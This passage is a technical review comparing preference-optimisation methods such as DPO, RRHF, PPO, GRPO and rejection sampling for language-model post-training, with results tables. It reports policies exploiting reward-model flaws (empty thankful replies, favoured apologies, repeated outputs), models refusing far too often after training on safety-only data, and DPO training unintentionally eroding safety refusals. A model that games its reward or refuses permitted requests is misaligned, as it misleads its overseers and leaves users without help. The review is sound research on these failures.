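DPO can lower the probability of the response it is supposed to favour. Its loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so the loss falls if both log-probabilities decrease and the rejected one decreases more. Suppose the preferred response starts with a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one with −52. If training moves them to −60 and −80, the gap grows from 2 to 20, but the preferred response becomes about 22,000 times less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell sharply on test data.

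Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, examined where the lost probability goes by training models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

They explain this geometrically. A language model scores each word by comparing the word's vector with a vector for the model's current internal state. DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. If the words have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors share, and the remainder can point towards something quite different.

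A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose each word's vector is a single number for how negative the word is, with 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". The update direction is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and each word's score changes in proportion to its number times −0.5. The score for "No" falls by 0.5, "Never" falls by 0.75 and "Yes" rises by 0.5. The loss falls because the score for "No" has risen relative to "Never", but the model is now more likely to answer "Yes".

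The same process can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

To find the training pairs responsible, they measured how similar the model's internal states are for the two responses:

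CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's internal state vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, respectively, and a higher score means greater similarity. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. This result is a problem for methods that rely on an SFT term to keep good text likely.

However, a fall in the probability of preferred responses isn't always harmful. If the reference model has already trained on these responses, their average log-probability relative to that model is roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative as soon as the policy changes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that summaries first improved as the preferred responses became less likely, and got worse only later. The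 effect depends on which responses gain the probability. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, it sometimes went to a harmless variant, such as "yes" in place of "Yes".

### RRHF's collapse with online sampling

Yuan and colleagues also ran RRHF on responses sampled during training from a copy of the policy, which they updated every 32 training steps. They kept the loss and the reward model the same.

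The average reward quickly rose to 0.34, compared with −1.02 after training on responses from the starting model and −1.24 for the human-preferred responses in the dataset. But perplexity, now measured with a separate GPT-2 model, rose from about 15 to 63.78. Yuan and colleagues read the responses and found friendly, empty text that thanked the user, accepted thanks and offered more help whatever the conversation was about.

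Online sampling makes over-optimisation possible because each round samples from the model updated in the previous round. If the reward model mistakenly ranks a sampled response first, both the ranking term and the SFT term make that response more likely, and the next samples contain more responses like it. With a fixed dataset, the model can learn to exploit a flaw in the reward model only if some response in the dataset already does.

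Yuan and colleagues then subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, with a coefficient of 0.01. The average reward fell to −0.86 and perplexity fell to 19.76, close to the 21.46 of the human-preferred responses. This reward was still higher than PPO's −1.03 and that of any RRHF run with samples drawn beforehand. However, the penalty requires a reference model and a coefficient to tune, two complications RRHF was meant to avoid.

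Because this happened with a ranking loss, exploitation of the reward can't be a fault of PPO alone. It comes from optimisation pressure, because any method that keeps finding and reinforcing high-scoring responses can eventually exploit the reward model's errors. The evidence is only one run with the penalty and one without, and Yuan and colleagues report no human ratings for the repaired model. Perplexity is also an unreliable warning sign, since RRHF trained on LLaMA's earlier samples had a perplexity of 67.12 with a reward of only −1.34.

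Later experiments suggest that the reference model is important in online training. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) studied SimPO, the DPO variant without a reference model, which works well on fixed data. They showed that, apart from its length normalisation and margin, SimPO corresponds to maximising reward plus a bonus for varied output. They then replaced the KL penalty with that bonus in online training on summaries.

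At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, models of all three sizes over-optimised. Lower rates stabilised the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, but the 1-billion-parameter model did about as well with no bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat SFT, even at a rate 20 times lower, but it trained well at 10⁻⁶ with a KL penalty. Each setting had only one run, which may explain why the middle-sized model did worst. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that a fixed dataset and a target margin partly replace the reference model in offline SimPO.

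Reward models continue to learn misleading patterns of this kind. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy's internal states looked different when it exploited this flaw, so the proposed remedy feeds information from the policy into the reward model during training.

### Over-optimisation curves

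Researchers usually study over-optimisation by plotting quality against the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. Quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.4, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 20, and the whole gain has disappeared at about 148.

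Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found similar curves for DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to over-optimise. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC that uses a reference model. For each combination, they tried seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When β allowed a large divergence, the best summaries often came after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

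The smallest model drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO, with its fixed target gap, was less prone to this, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline with DPO, so longer summaries can't be the only cause. A more basic cause is that these losses do little to constrain the probabilities of responses outside the dataset.

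Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as the formula, so the results don't favour either one. The curves also can't show which family over-optimises less, because the two studies measured quality on different scales.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that DPO's loss and its accuracy at predicting preferences had little relation to the quality of the summaries. So a team can't rely on either to tell when quality has peaked and training should stop, and has to judge responses from several stages of training.

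One remedy is to adjust the strength of the KL penalty during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does this with ε-DPO. The best performance of ε-DPO was higher than DPO's, and its performance improved more for a given KL divergence than that of variants that update the reference model. For reinforcement learning, a team can collect new human judgements and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

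*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates how much reward an ideal policy can gain at a given penalty β. The gain is exactly

β · ( KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π) )

In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards 1 and 0, the best policy at β = 1 picks the better response 73% of the time. Expected reward rises by 0.23, and the two divergences are 0.11 and 0.12. Earlier work had suggested that the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. A square-root rule that is accurate for small changes gives a gain of 0.24 here, close to the actual 0.23. At β = 0.1 the rule gives 0.59, although no policy can gain more than 0.5.

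The formula applies to whichever reward the policy optimises, so a policy can achieve the full gain under a flawed reward model while its true quality falls. The same paper proves that this drop in quality can grow as the reward model's errors increase or the KL penalty weakens, and that averaging several reward models reduces it.

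## Results in dialogue, where a learned model gives the reward

No program can check whether a reply in a conversation is helpful, so a learned reward model supplies the training signal and often scores the results. On a widely used dialogue dataset, RRHF matched PPO in 2023, but PPO did much better than RRHF in a retest a year later. The retest used a different base model and a different judge, and may also have used different training responses.

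### RRHF's original comparison with PPO

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset contains conversations with an AI assistant, each with two replies and a person's choice between them. Yuan and colleagues used it to train three 7-billion-parameter models with RRHF and PPO: LLaMA, Alpaca, and a version of Alpaca with extra SFT on the preferred replies. The same reward model scored replies in both training and evaluation.

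| Starting model | Reward before training | After PPO | After RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca with extra SFT | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |

The RRHF column uses training replies generated with diverse beam search, which makes the replies to each prompt differ more from one another. With top-p sampling, which draws tokens at random and was also used for PPO, RRHF reached a reward of −0.96 on Alpaca.

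PPO's score on Alpaca is not hard to match. Sampling four replies from Alpaca and keeping the one with the highest reward gave a score of −0.97 without further training. Best-of-four moves the output only slightly away from the original model, so PPO should be able to gain more than that. RRHF reached −0.86 with fresh samples and a KL penalty. The PPO run was probably weak, perhaps because its settings came from a different model.

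The human evaluation is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the reward model. Crowd workers compared RRHF's replies with PPO's on 100 pairs and preferred RRHF's 27 times and PPO's 25 times, with 48 ties. Excluding ties, RRHF won 52% of the comparisons, but with so few of them its true share could be anywhere from about 39% to 65%. This rules out a large difference but not a moderate one. On a shared set of 30 pairs, two workers gave the same verdict 57.7% of the time on average and opposite verdicts 15.6% of the time.

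Yuan and colleagues also compared the methods on film reviews. A small GPT-2 model completed each review, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive text. The PPO results came from an earlier paper that used the same classifier and starting model.

| Training | Reward without KL penalty | Reward with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.796 | 0.626 |
| RRHF, own samples drawn beforehand | 0.799 | not tested |
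| RRHF, own samples and the dataset's text | 0.861 | not tested |
| RRHF, samples drawn during training | 0.990 | 0.635 |

The SFT model scored 0.539. When RRHF and PPO both sampled during training and had the same KL penalty, their rewards were nearly equal. Without the penalty, RRHF's reward rose to 0.990, but the model had learned to recommend the film in the same words whatever the review said. In this experiment, the KL penalty affected the reward far more than the choice of method did.

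### The 2024 retest

Xu and colleagues returned to the Helpful and Harmless data, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They scored the results with an OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training. They also had GPT-4 compare each model's replies to 100 prompts with the dataset's preferred replies and with the SFT model's replies. In each set of 100 comparisons in the table, those not listed as wins or losses are ties. Iterated DPO trains the model on its own replies, labeled by a reward model.

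| Training | Judge's reward | Wins and losses against preferred replies | Wins and losses against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | not reported | not applicable |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 28 to 39 | 29 to 34 |
| PRO | 0.529 | 37 to 37 | 34 to 33 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55 to 24 | 53 to 16 |
| Iterated DPO | 0.678 | 55 to 27 | 54 to 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57 to 22 | 58 to 13 |

RRHF and PRO were no better than SFT, while PPO was clearly better. Even the basic version of PPO with small batches scored 0.706 on this task, so careful tuning doesn't explain the difference.

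### Whether the loss or the samples explain the reversal

The training responses may explain RRHF's poor result, because its performance depends heavily on them. Xu and colleagues say that they trained DPO on the dataset's pairs, but not which responses they used for RRHF and PRO. If they used the same pairs, RRHF's poor result is to be expected from Yuan and colleagues' experiments, where the Alpaca model got worse when it trained on the dataset's replies alone.

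RRHF also did worse against the dataset's preferred replies in the retest. Yuan and colleagues' RRHF model, which had its own samples in the training data, beat those replies 59 to 11, with 30 ties. In the retest, RRHF lost to them 28 to 39. Some of the earlier success came from Alpaca, which already scored slightly higher than the preferred replies before RRHF training (−1.18 against −1.24). The comparisons also used different judges, with crowd workers in the first and GPT-4 in the second.

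The loss probably matters too. DPO trained on the dataset's pairs and still beat the preferred replies 55 to 24. RRHF and PRO have an SFT term that ties them to the quality of the best reply in the list, which DPO lacks. If all three methods used the same pairs, this difference would explain DPO's lead over RRHF and PRO. Nobody has run RRHF with fresh samples in this setup, so the effects of the samples and the loss can't be fully separated.

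For DPO, the study did test fresh samples, and this iterated version closed about 60% of the gap in reward between DPO and PPO. Iterated DPO also added a reward model, so the fresh samples may not account for all of the gain. When GPT-4 judged the models' replies against the preferred replies, iterated DPO's record was slightly worse than ordinary DPO's.

Direct comparisons favoured PPO by modest margins:

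| Comparison | GPT-4: PPO wins, ties, losses | People: PPO wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO against DPO | 42, 28, 30 | 45, 26, 29 |
| PPO against iterated DPO | 36, 36, 28 | 38, 29, 33 |

All four results favour PPO, but GPT-4 and the human judges agreed on only about 60% of individual comparisons. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 about one time in five. PPO's lead over iterated DPO is even smaller, so there is only weak evidence that PPO produces better dialogue than a ranking loss with fresh samples.

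PPO's lead also depends on the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, which Xu and colleagues used for the main comparison, PPO scored 0.107 higher than DPO. Doubling β lowered PPO's score to 0.629 and DPO's to 0.597, reducing the lead to 0.032.

The preference data made as much difference as the algorithm. When Xu and colleagues trained on only the "helpful-base" part of the dataset, PPO scored 0.602 and DPO 0.544. PPO kept 38% of the gain over SFT that it had made with the full dataset, and DPO kept 14%. PPO with the smaller dataset did slightly worse than DPO with the full one.

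### Safe but unhelpful replies

A single reward can hide a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. The SafeRLHF dataset exposes it with separate labels for which response in a pair is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. Xu and colleagues combined these labels by preferring the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise.

They then removed some of the pairs to see how the data affected each method. The table shows helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset, as scored by an evaluation model that was not used in training. All runs use Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

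| Preference data | DPO helpfulness | DPO safe responses | PPO helpfulness | PPO safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −1.62 | 71.8% | +1.69 | 99.5% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | +2.46 | 80.8% | +5.88 | 92.6% |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

Under the labelling rule, only pairs in which both responses are safe give information about helpfulness. Removing these pairs left only safety to learn, and the models trained with both methods became unhelpful. The effect was stronger with PPO, whose model often refused to answer, since a refusal is always safe. This is over-optimisation caused by the preference data, and PPO, which optimised the reward more effectively, gave the worse result.

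Xu and colleagues' main comparison uses the last DPO run in the table, which is the safest and the least helpful. The DPO run with only the unsafe pairs removed was more helpful than PPO on all pairs, but one in five of its responses was unsafe. No DPO run in these tests matched PPO on both helpfulness and safety.

Fresh samples fixed DPO's safety problem but barely changed its helpfulness. Starting from an SFT model trained on safe responses, iterated DPO gave safe responses 99.9% of the time after four rounds, but its helpfulness was −2.96, compared with −3.22 after the first round. PPO from the same starting point scored +4.47 for helpfulness with 99.6% safe responses. With the original Llama, iterated DPO was also slightly safer than PPO (100% against 98.6%) but less helpful (−2.79 against +0.66).

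This is stronger evidence for PPO than the Helpful and Harmless results, because iterated DPO also used fresh samples and a learned reward model. Xu and colleagues don't explain the gap. It is possibly because DPO ignores the size of the reward, so it treats a refusal that narrowly beats a slightly risky answer the same as one that beats a dangerous answer.

### Larger models and better preference data

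The Tulu team, which develops open language models, found a much smaller gap between PPO and DPO. They trained 13-billion-parameter models on five preference datasets and tested a broad range of skills, not only dialogue. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. Its largest lead was 2.9 points, in coding, but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

Better preference data helped more than switching algorithms. The best data were synthetic and diverse, with separate ratings for different aspects of each response. Correctly identifying the better response in each pair mattered more than the quality of the responses. This makes sense for a method that learns from contrasts, because it can learn what makes one response better even when both are mediocre.

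A member of the team describes this work in the newsletter Interconnects. Switching to PPO with the data unchanged added 1.2 points. Using a reward model with 70 billion parameters then raised some scores but not others, and adding more reasoning prompts didn't reliably help either. The PPO models scored well on AlpacaEval even after its correction for length, but their answers were far too wordy. Scores from an AI judge can therefore overstate how much PPO has improved a chatbot, which is also a risk in Xu and colleagues' comparisons.

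PPO did not always perform better in practice. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, describe an 11-billion-parameter model for Polish. They built a Polish reward model and trained against it with PPO, but the results were no better than with DPO. They also tried SimPO and two other preference losses before choosing DPO-Positive, a version of DPO that penalises any fall in the preferred response's probability below its value under the reference model.

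The penalty counters DPO's tendency to make preferred responses less likely. When the preferred response's log-probability falls, DPO-Positive multiplies the fall by a coefficient (2.5 for Bielik) and subtracts the result from the term inside σ. The loss can then rise even if the rejected response has become much less likely, so training has to restore the preferred response's probability.

Ociepa and colleagues used about 72,000 preference examples. Large models scored each response from 0 to 10, and the team discarded pairs whose scores were less than two points apart. This filtering probably suited a ranking loss, since it removed the pairs whose order was most doubtful. The team aimed for a consistent style of formatting, dialogue and storytelling, and did not focus on safety. Bielik did well without PPO, but the methods can't be compared from this work because the team gives no scores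 or settings for its PPO run.

### Comparisons since 2025

RRHF's tie with PPO and its defeat in the retest are now mainly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, and *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark of seventeen algorithms, includes neither RRHF nor PRO. The comparison of offline DPO with PPO is also dated, because the two methods differ in their training samples as well as their loss. Even so, a 2026 survey by Zeng and colleagues cites Xu and colleagues' GPT-4 comparison as evidence for PPO over DPO.

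*DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a new training method, argues that a fairer comparison would give methods the same reward model and prompts and have them generate the same amount of text. Ordinary DPO does not meet these conditions because it uses no explicit reward model. Online DPO and GRPO can meet them, and in the comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues, each was ahead on one test of open-ended requests.

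Spangher and colleagues came close to this standard. They trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and on the Helpful and Harmless data. They gave each algorithm the same tuning budget, with three values for each of three settings, and collected new preferences for DPO during training. The best group included DPO, the related method IPO, REINFORCE with a baseline, GRPO, and SFT on the best of several samples, but not PPO.

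Ranking losses and reinforcement learning both reached the top group with the same model, reward and tuning budget. Spangher and colleagues suggest that PPO did worse because its limits on each update, combined with a KL penalty, restricted the policy too much. Their best settings support this only partly, since DPO did best on the Helpful and Harmless data with the strongest KL penalty they tried.

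The ranking is also rough. A larger Gemma model judged each policy against the SFT model on 200 prompts, which leaves a margin of error of about seven points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. Some policies earned high rewards by repeating the same output. The order may change with size too, as it did for the offline methods in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*

An experiment on the Helpful and Harmless data shows that the order of the methods can also change between model families. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO with training that optimises a reward directly, using Qwen and Gemma models that could already follow instructions. The table shows how often each trained model beat its original version, excluding ties.

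| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO on the original model | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward on the original model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| DPO after SFT | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward after SFT | 73.8% | 75.9% |

After SFT, DPO beat direct reward training by 8 points on Qwen but trailed it by almost 22 points on Gemma. Most of DPO's success on Qwen came from SFT, which alone had reached 79.0%. Without SFT, DPO didn't improve either model. Xu and colleagues' DPO results on safety data also depended on earlier SFT. Direct reward training depended much less on the starting point, at least for Qwen.

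Improving the reward model can help about as much as refreshing the samples. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward model that judges responses against written criteria. On WildBench, a test built from real user requests, iterated DPO scored 55.7, which was 2.0 points higher than a single round and 1.7 points higher than iterated DPO with an earlier reward model of the same kind.

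*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* replaces the clip used in standard PPO with a limit based on how much probability an update moves. With a learned reward model, this method reached higher rewards than GRPO on the Helpful and Harmless data and on another preference dataset. Its 4-billion-parameter Qwen model won 80.9% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval. The experiments on the two datasets had no online ranking loss as a baseline, so they don't show whether the method would also beat DPO.

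PPO's value model may still be useful when the reward is noisy. *DVPO* (2025) tests several algorithms on real-world dialogue in five areas, including healthcare and travel, with deliberately imperfect rewards. PPO averaged 85.2%, and DVPO, which predicts a distribution of future rewards instead of a single value, averaged 86.8%. Methods based on GRPO were more than 20 points behind DVPO in most areas and scored 30% to 50% in the hardest ones, probably because one wrong reward can distort the baseline of a whole GRPO group but has little effect on a value model trained on many responses.

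## Results in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked

In mathematics and programming, a verifier can both supply the training reward and score the final test, so comparisons don't depend on a reward model or an AI judge. In 2024, PPO beat DPO by a wide margin on programming contests. Later experiments, mostly in mathematics, are harder to interpret. Training only on correct answers nearly matched GRPO in one study but scored 8 to 11 points lower in another. Several developers now use both approaches, running DPO first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

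### Programming contests in 2024

Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama model on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. For each test problem, the model wrote 1,000 programs. The researchers ran the programs on the example tests in the problem statement and submitted ten programs to the hidden tests.

| Training | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% |
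| DPO | 0% |
| Iterated DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

DPO used the correct and incorrect programs that come with the dataset, and after one pass the model solved none of the problems. Iterated DPO did slightly better but still lost most of the SFT model's ability. PPO also beat AlphaCode, a 41-billion-parameter model built for programming contests, which scored 16.4%.

The other test was APPS, where PPO's success depended heavily on its settings. The table shows the share of introductory problems each model solved within five attempts.

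| Model size | SFT | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

Iterated DPO did worse than SFT at every model size, on both these problems and the harder ones. PPO didn't beat SFT with the smallest model either, but its lead grew with model size.

The preference pairs are a more likely cause of DPO's failure than noisy rewards, because the tests are nearly always right. For each APPS problem, the starting model wrote five programs, and the tests showed which were correct. At competition level, the 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved 3.9% of test problems in five attempts. If the competition-level training problems were about as hard for it, roughly 96% of them had no correct sample, so the researchers had to use the dataset's own solution as the preferred response.

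A pair like that gives the policy little information about programming. The human's program is correct and the model's is not, but they also differ in variable names, layout and choice of algorithm, and learning any of these differences lowers DPO's loss. The policy would also almost never have written the human's program itself, so training may lower the probability of failed programs more than it raises the probability of correct ones. Because most of a failed program is ordinary Python, lowering its probability can damage the model's ability to write code at all, much as Wang and colleagues saw with ranking losses in mathematics.

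PPO gives rare successes more weight. Suppose the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, the reward is 1 or 0, and the value model correctly predicts this success rate. With λ at 1, a correct program starts with an advantage of 0.98 and a failed one with −0.02. In 50 attempts, the one success gets as much weight as the 49 failures together. DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, so on hard problems the many pairs without a correct sample dominate the update. PPO still needs some successes to learn from, which may be why it produced no gain at 7 billion parameters and its largest gain at 34 billion.

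DPO can still work when a program checks the answers. Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO matched GRPO on Math500, but their model could already solve almost half of those problems, so correct and incorrect samples were both easy to find. Most of the newer controlled comparisons also use mathematics, so the evidence on code is rather old.

### Training only on correct answers

Rejection sampling discards failures, so it needs no method for using them. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared one version, RAFT, with PPO and GRPO. In each iteration, the current policy writes four solutions to each of 1,024 problems, drawn from a collection of about 860,000, and is then trained on the correct ones with SFT. An improved version, RAFT++, adds PPO's probability ratio and clip.

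The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests. The plain policy gradient gives every correct answer a reward of +1 and every wrong one −1, with no baseline.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterated DPO | 48.8% | not reported |
| Plain policy gradient | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
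| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

On both models, RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO and beat PPO. Iterated DPO scored lowest of the methods used to train Qwen, but this is weak evidence against ranking losses because almost two thirds of its gap to GRPO comes from one test, Minerva Math, and iterated DPO ran on different software from the other methods.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the policy gradient gives wrong answers no weight and reduces to SFT on the correct ones, which makes RAFT's success less surprising. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small mathematics model, makes the same point about rejection sampling with fresh responses. Subtracting the group's average reward, as Dr. GRPO does, makes the gradient less noisy but doesn't change its average direction. Wrong answers still lose probability under RAFT, because the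 probabilities of all responses must add up to one.

RAFT, the plain policy gradient and Dr. GRPO therefore all optimize the same objective on fresh samples. Any differences between them must come from noise, how each implementation averages its loss, or taking several steps on the same batch.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, the entropy of the RAFT++ policy fell quickly. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so low entropy means the policy tries fewer different solutions. When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 on the Llama model, entropy stayed higher and later results were better. Training on wrong answers may therefore help mainly by keeping the policy's attempts varied.

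Xiong and colleagues also investigated why GRPO beats the plain policy gradient. If all four answers to a problem are wrong, the plain version lowers the probability of all four and has no correct answer to reinforce. Dropping these problems brought the largest improvement. Dropping problems with only correct answers made little difference, as did dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. They conclude that GRPO works mostly because it ignores problems that the policy never solves.

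This explanation seems incomplete. Subtracting the group's average reward also gives those problems zero weight, yet in the same experiments this change alone didn't raise the reward and moved the policy further from its starting point. The way these variants weight the remaining problems must also matter.

### A controlled study with a large gap

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found a much larger difference. The task was a kind of arithmetic puzzle that a program can generate and solve. A typical problem might be to take the integers from 10 to 60 that are divisible by 7, add 3 to each, and find the median (38). The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and all the training used LoRA adapters.

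GRPO ran for 300 steps, sampling eight responses to each of eight problems per step, for a total of 19,200 responses. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning used 192 responses per problem, all sampled from the starting model before training, which also totals 19,200 for a set of 100 problems. One training set contained only easy problems, and another mixed easy, medium and hard ones. A third kept the 73 problems from the mixed set that the starting model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts, so rejection sampling had only 14,016 responses on that set.

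The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 67.3%.

| Training problems | Rejection sampling | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

Poor tuning of rejection sampling can't explain the gap. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for it on each set of problems, but used only one recipe, from an earlier paper, for GRPO. GRPO's responses were longer and more often cut off at the length limit, and cut-off responses were marked wrong. Even if every cut-off response from rejection sampling had been right and every one from GRPO wrong, GRPO would still have led by at least 6.0 points.

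Chaudhry predicted that GRPO's advantage came mostly from the problems it learns from, since it ignores those where the model's answers are all right or all wrong. If so, rejection sampling should have caught up with GRPO when trained on the 73 problems that the model sometimes solved. Instead, it scored 2.7 points lower than when trained on the full mixed set. The drop is small enough to be noise, but the predicted improvement did not happen.

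Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The starting model solved 29.0% of the hard test problems, and the model trained with GRPO on the mixed set solved 58.0%. No version of rejection sampling with a single round of samples got above 29.7%. GRPO mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, rather than able to solve entirely new kinds of problem. With 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the starting model already solved 98.0%, slightly more than the GRPO models.

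### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways that could produce a larger or smaller gap:

| | Xiong and colleagues | Chaudhry |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | About 860,000, from schools and competitions | 73 or 100 generated puzzles |
| Sampling for the correct-only method | Every iteration | Once, or three times |
| Main measure | Average of 16 sampled answers | One answer, always using the most likely token |
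| GRPO's lead | 0.2 to 4.0 points | 7.7 to 10.9 points |

The most obvious possible explanation for the differing results is how often the methods sample. RAFT is closely related to the policy gradient only if the responses come from the current policy. When all the samples come from the starting model, several passes through them teach the policy to imitate that model's correct answers, and the training data never includes the mistakes or better solutions the policy would produce later.

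Sampling responses only once also fixes the balance between easy and hard problems in the training data. In Chaudhry's mixed set, about a third of the problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses, or 7%. With a single round of sampling, that share doesn't change. RAFT samples again at each iteration, so if the policy starts to solve a hard problem more often, RAFT collects more correct answers to it. GRPO samples eight responses each time a problem comes up, regardless of difficulty.

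Chaudhry tested part of this explanation by running rejection sampling on the 73 problems in three rounds, each sampling from the model trained in the previous round. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, which recovers 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. This figure is uncertain because the three-round version also took more training steps, and testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

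The remaining 7.7 points don't measure the value of training on wrong answers, because GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, used a higher learning rate and trained on more responses. Nobody has tested rejection sampling with fresh responses at every step on the same small set of puzzles. I expect this to recover a good deal more than 30%, but probably not everything, since Xiong and colleagues' policy also stopped producing varied responses after about 100 iterations, even with far more problems to learn from.

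GRPO's lead over rejection sampling was larger when Chaudhry averaged over sampled answers, as Xiong and colleagues did. On this measure, rejection sampling did improve on the starting model, from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%, but GRPO reached at least 70.1%. A control run that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%, so better formatting could account for all of rejection sampling's gain.

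### Small models and missing failures

Correct-only training can also fail outright, even with fresh samples. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school problems and removed parts of GRPO one at a time. "Positive-only GRPO" ignores every response with a below-average reward. "GRPO without ratio or clip" keeps the group advantages but drops PPO's limits on each update. The table shows average accuracy on five English mathematics tests.

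| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.6% | 37.3% | 20.1% |
| GRPO without ratio or clip | 26.5% | 38.3% | 20.2% |
| Positive-only GRPO | 17.0% | 35.7% | 19.8% |
| RAFT | 8.7% | 36.0% | 19.0% |

On the smallest model, RAFT and positive-only GRPO collapsed within 20 steps into extremely short answers, and both ended below the 19.8% the model scored before training. The reward may have contributed, because it gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. When every answer in a group was wrong, a bare guess in the right format could still score highest, and both methods would reinforce it. GRPO would too, but it also learns from groups in which such guesses score lower than correct answers.

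On the two larger models, the differences are only one or two points. The averages also give a lot of weight to AMC23, where one problem is worth 2.5 points. Without that test, GRPO's lead over RAFT on the 1.5-billion-parameter model grows from 1.3 to 2.9 points.

Carrino and colleagues conclude that clipping is unnecessary, but Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ without clipping did worse than ordinary RAFT. The number of updates per batch may explain the disagreement. Carrino and colleagues' simplified method assumes that the responses come from the current policy, so clipping would have no effect, while RAFT++ makes several updates on each batch.

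### Selecting responses is not ranking them

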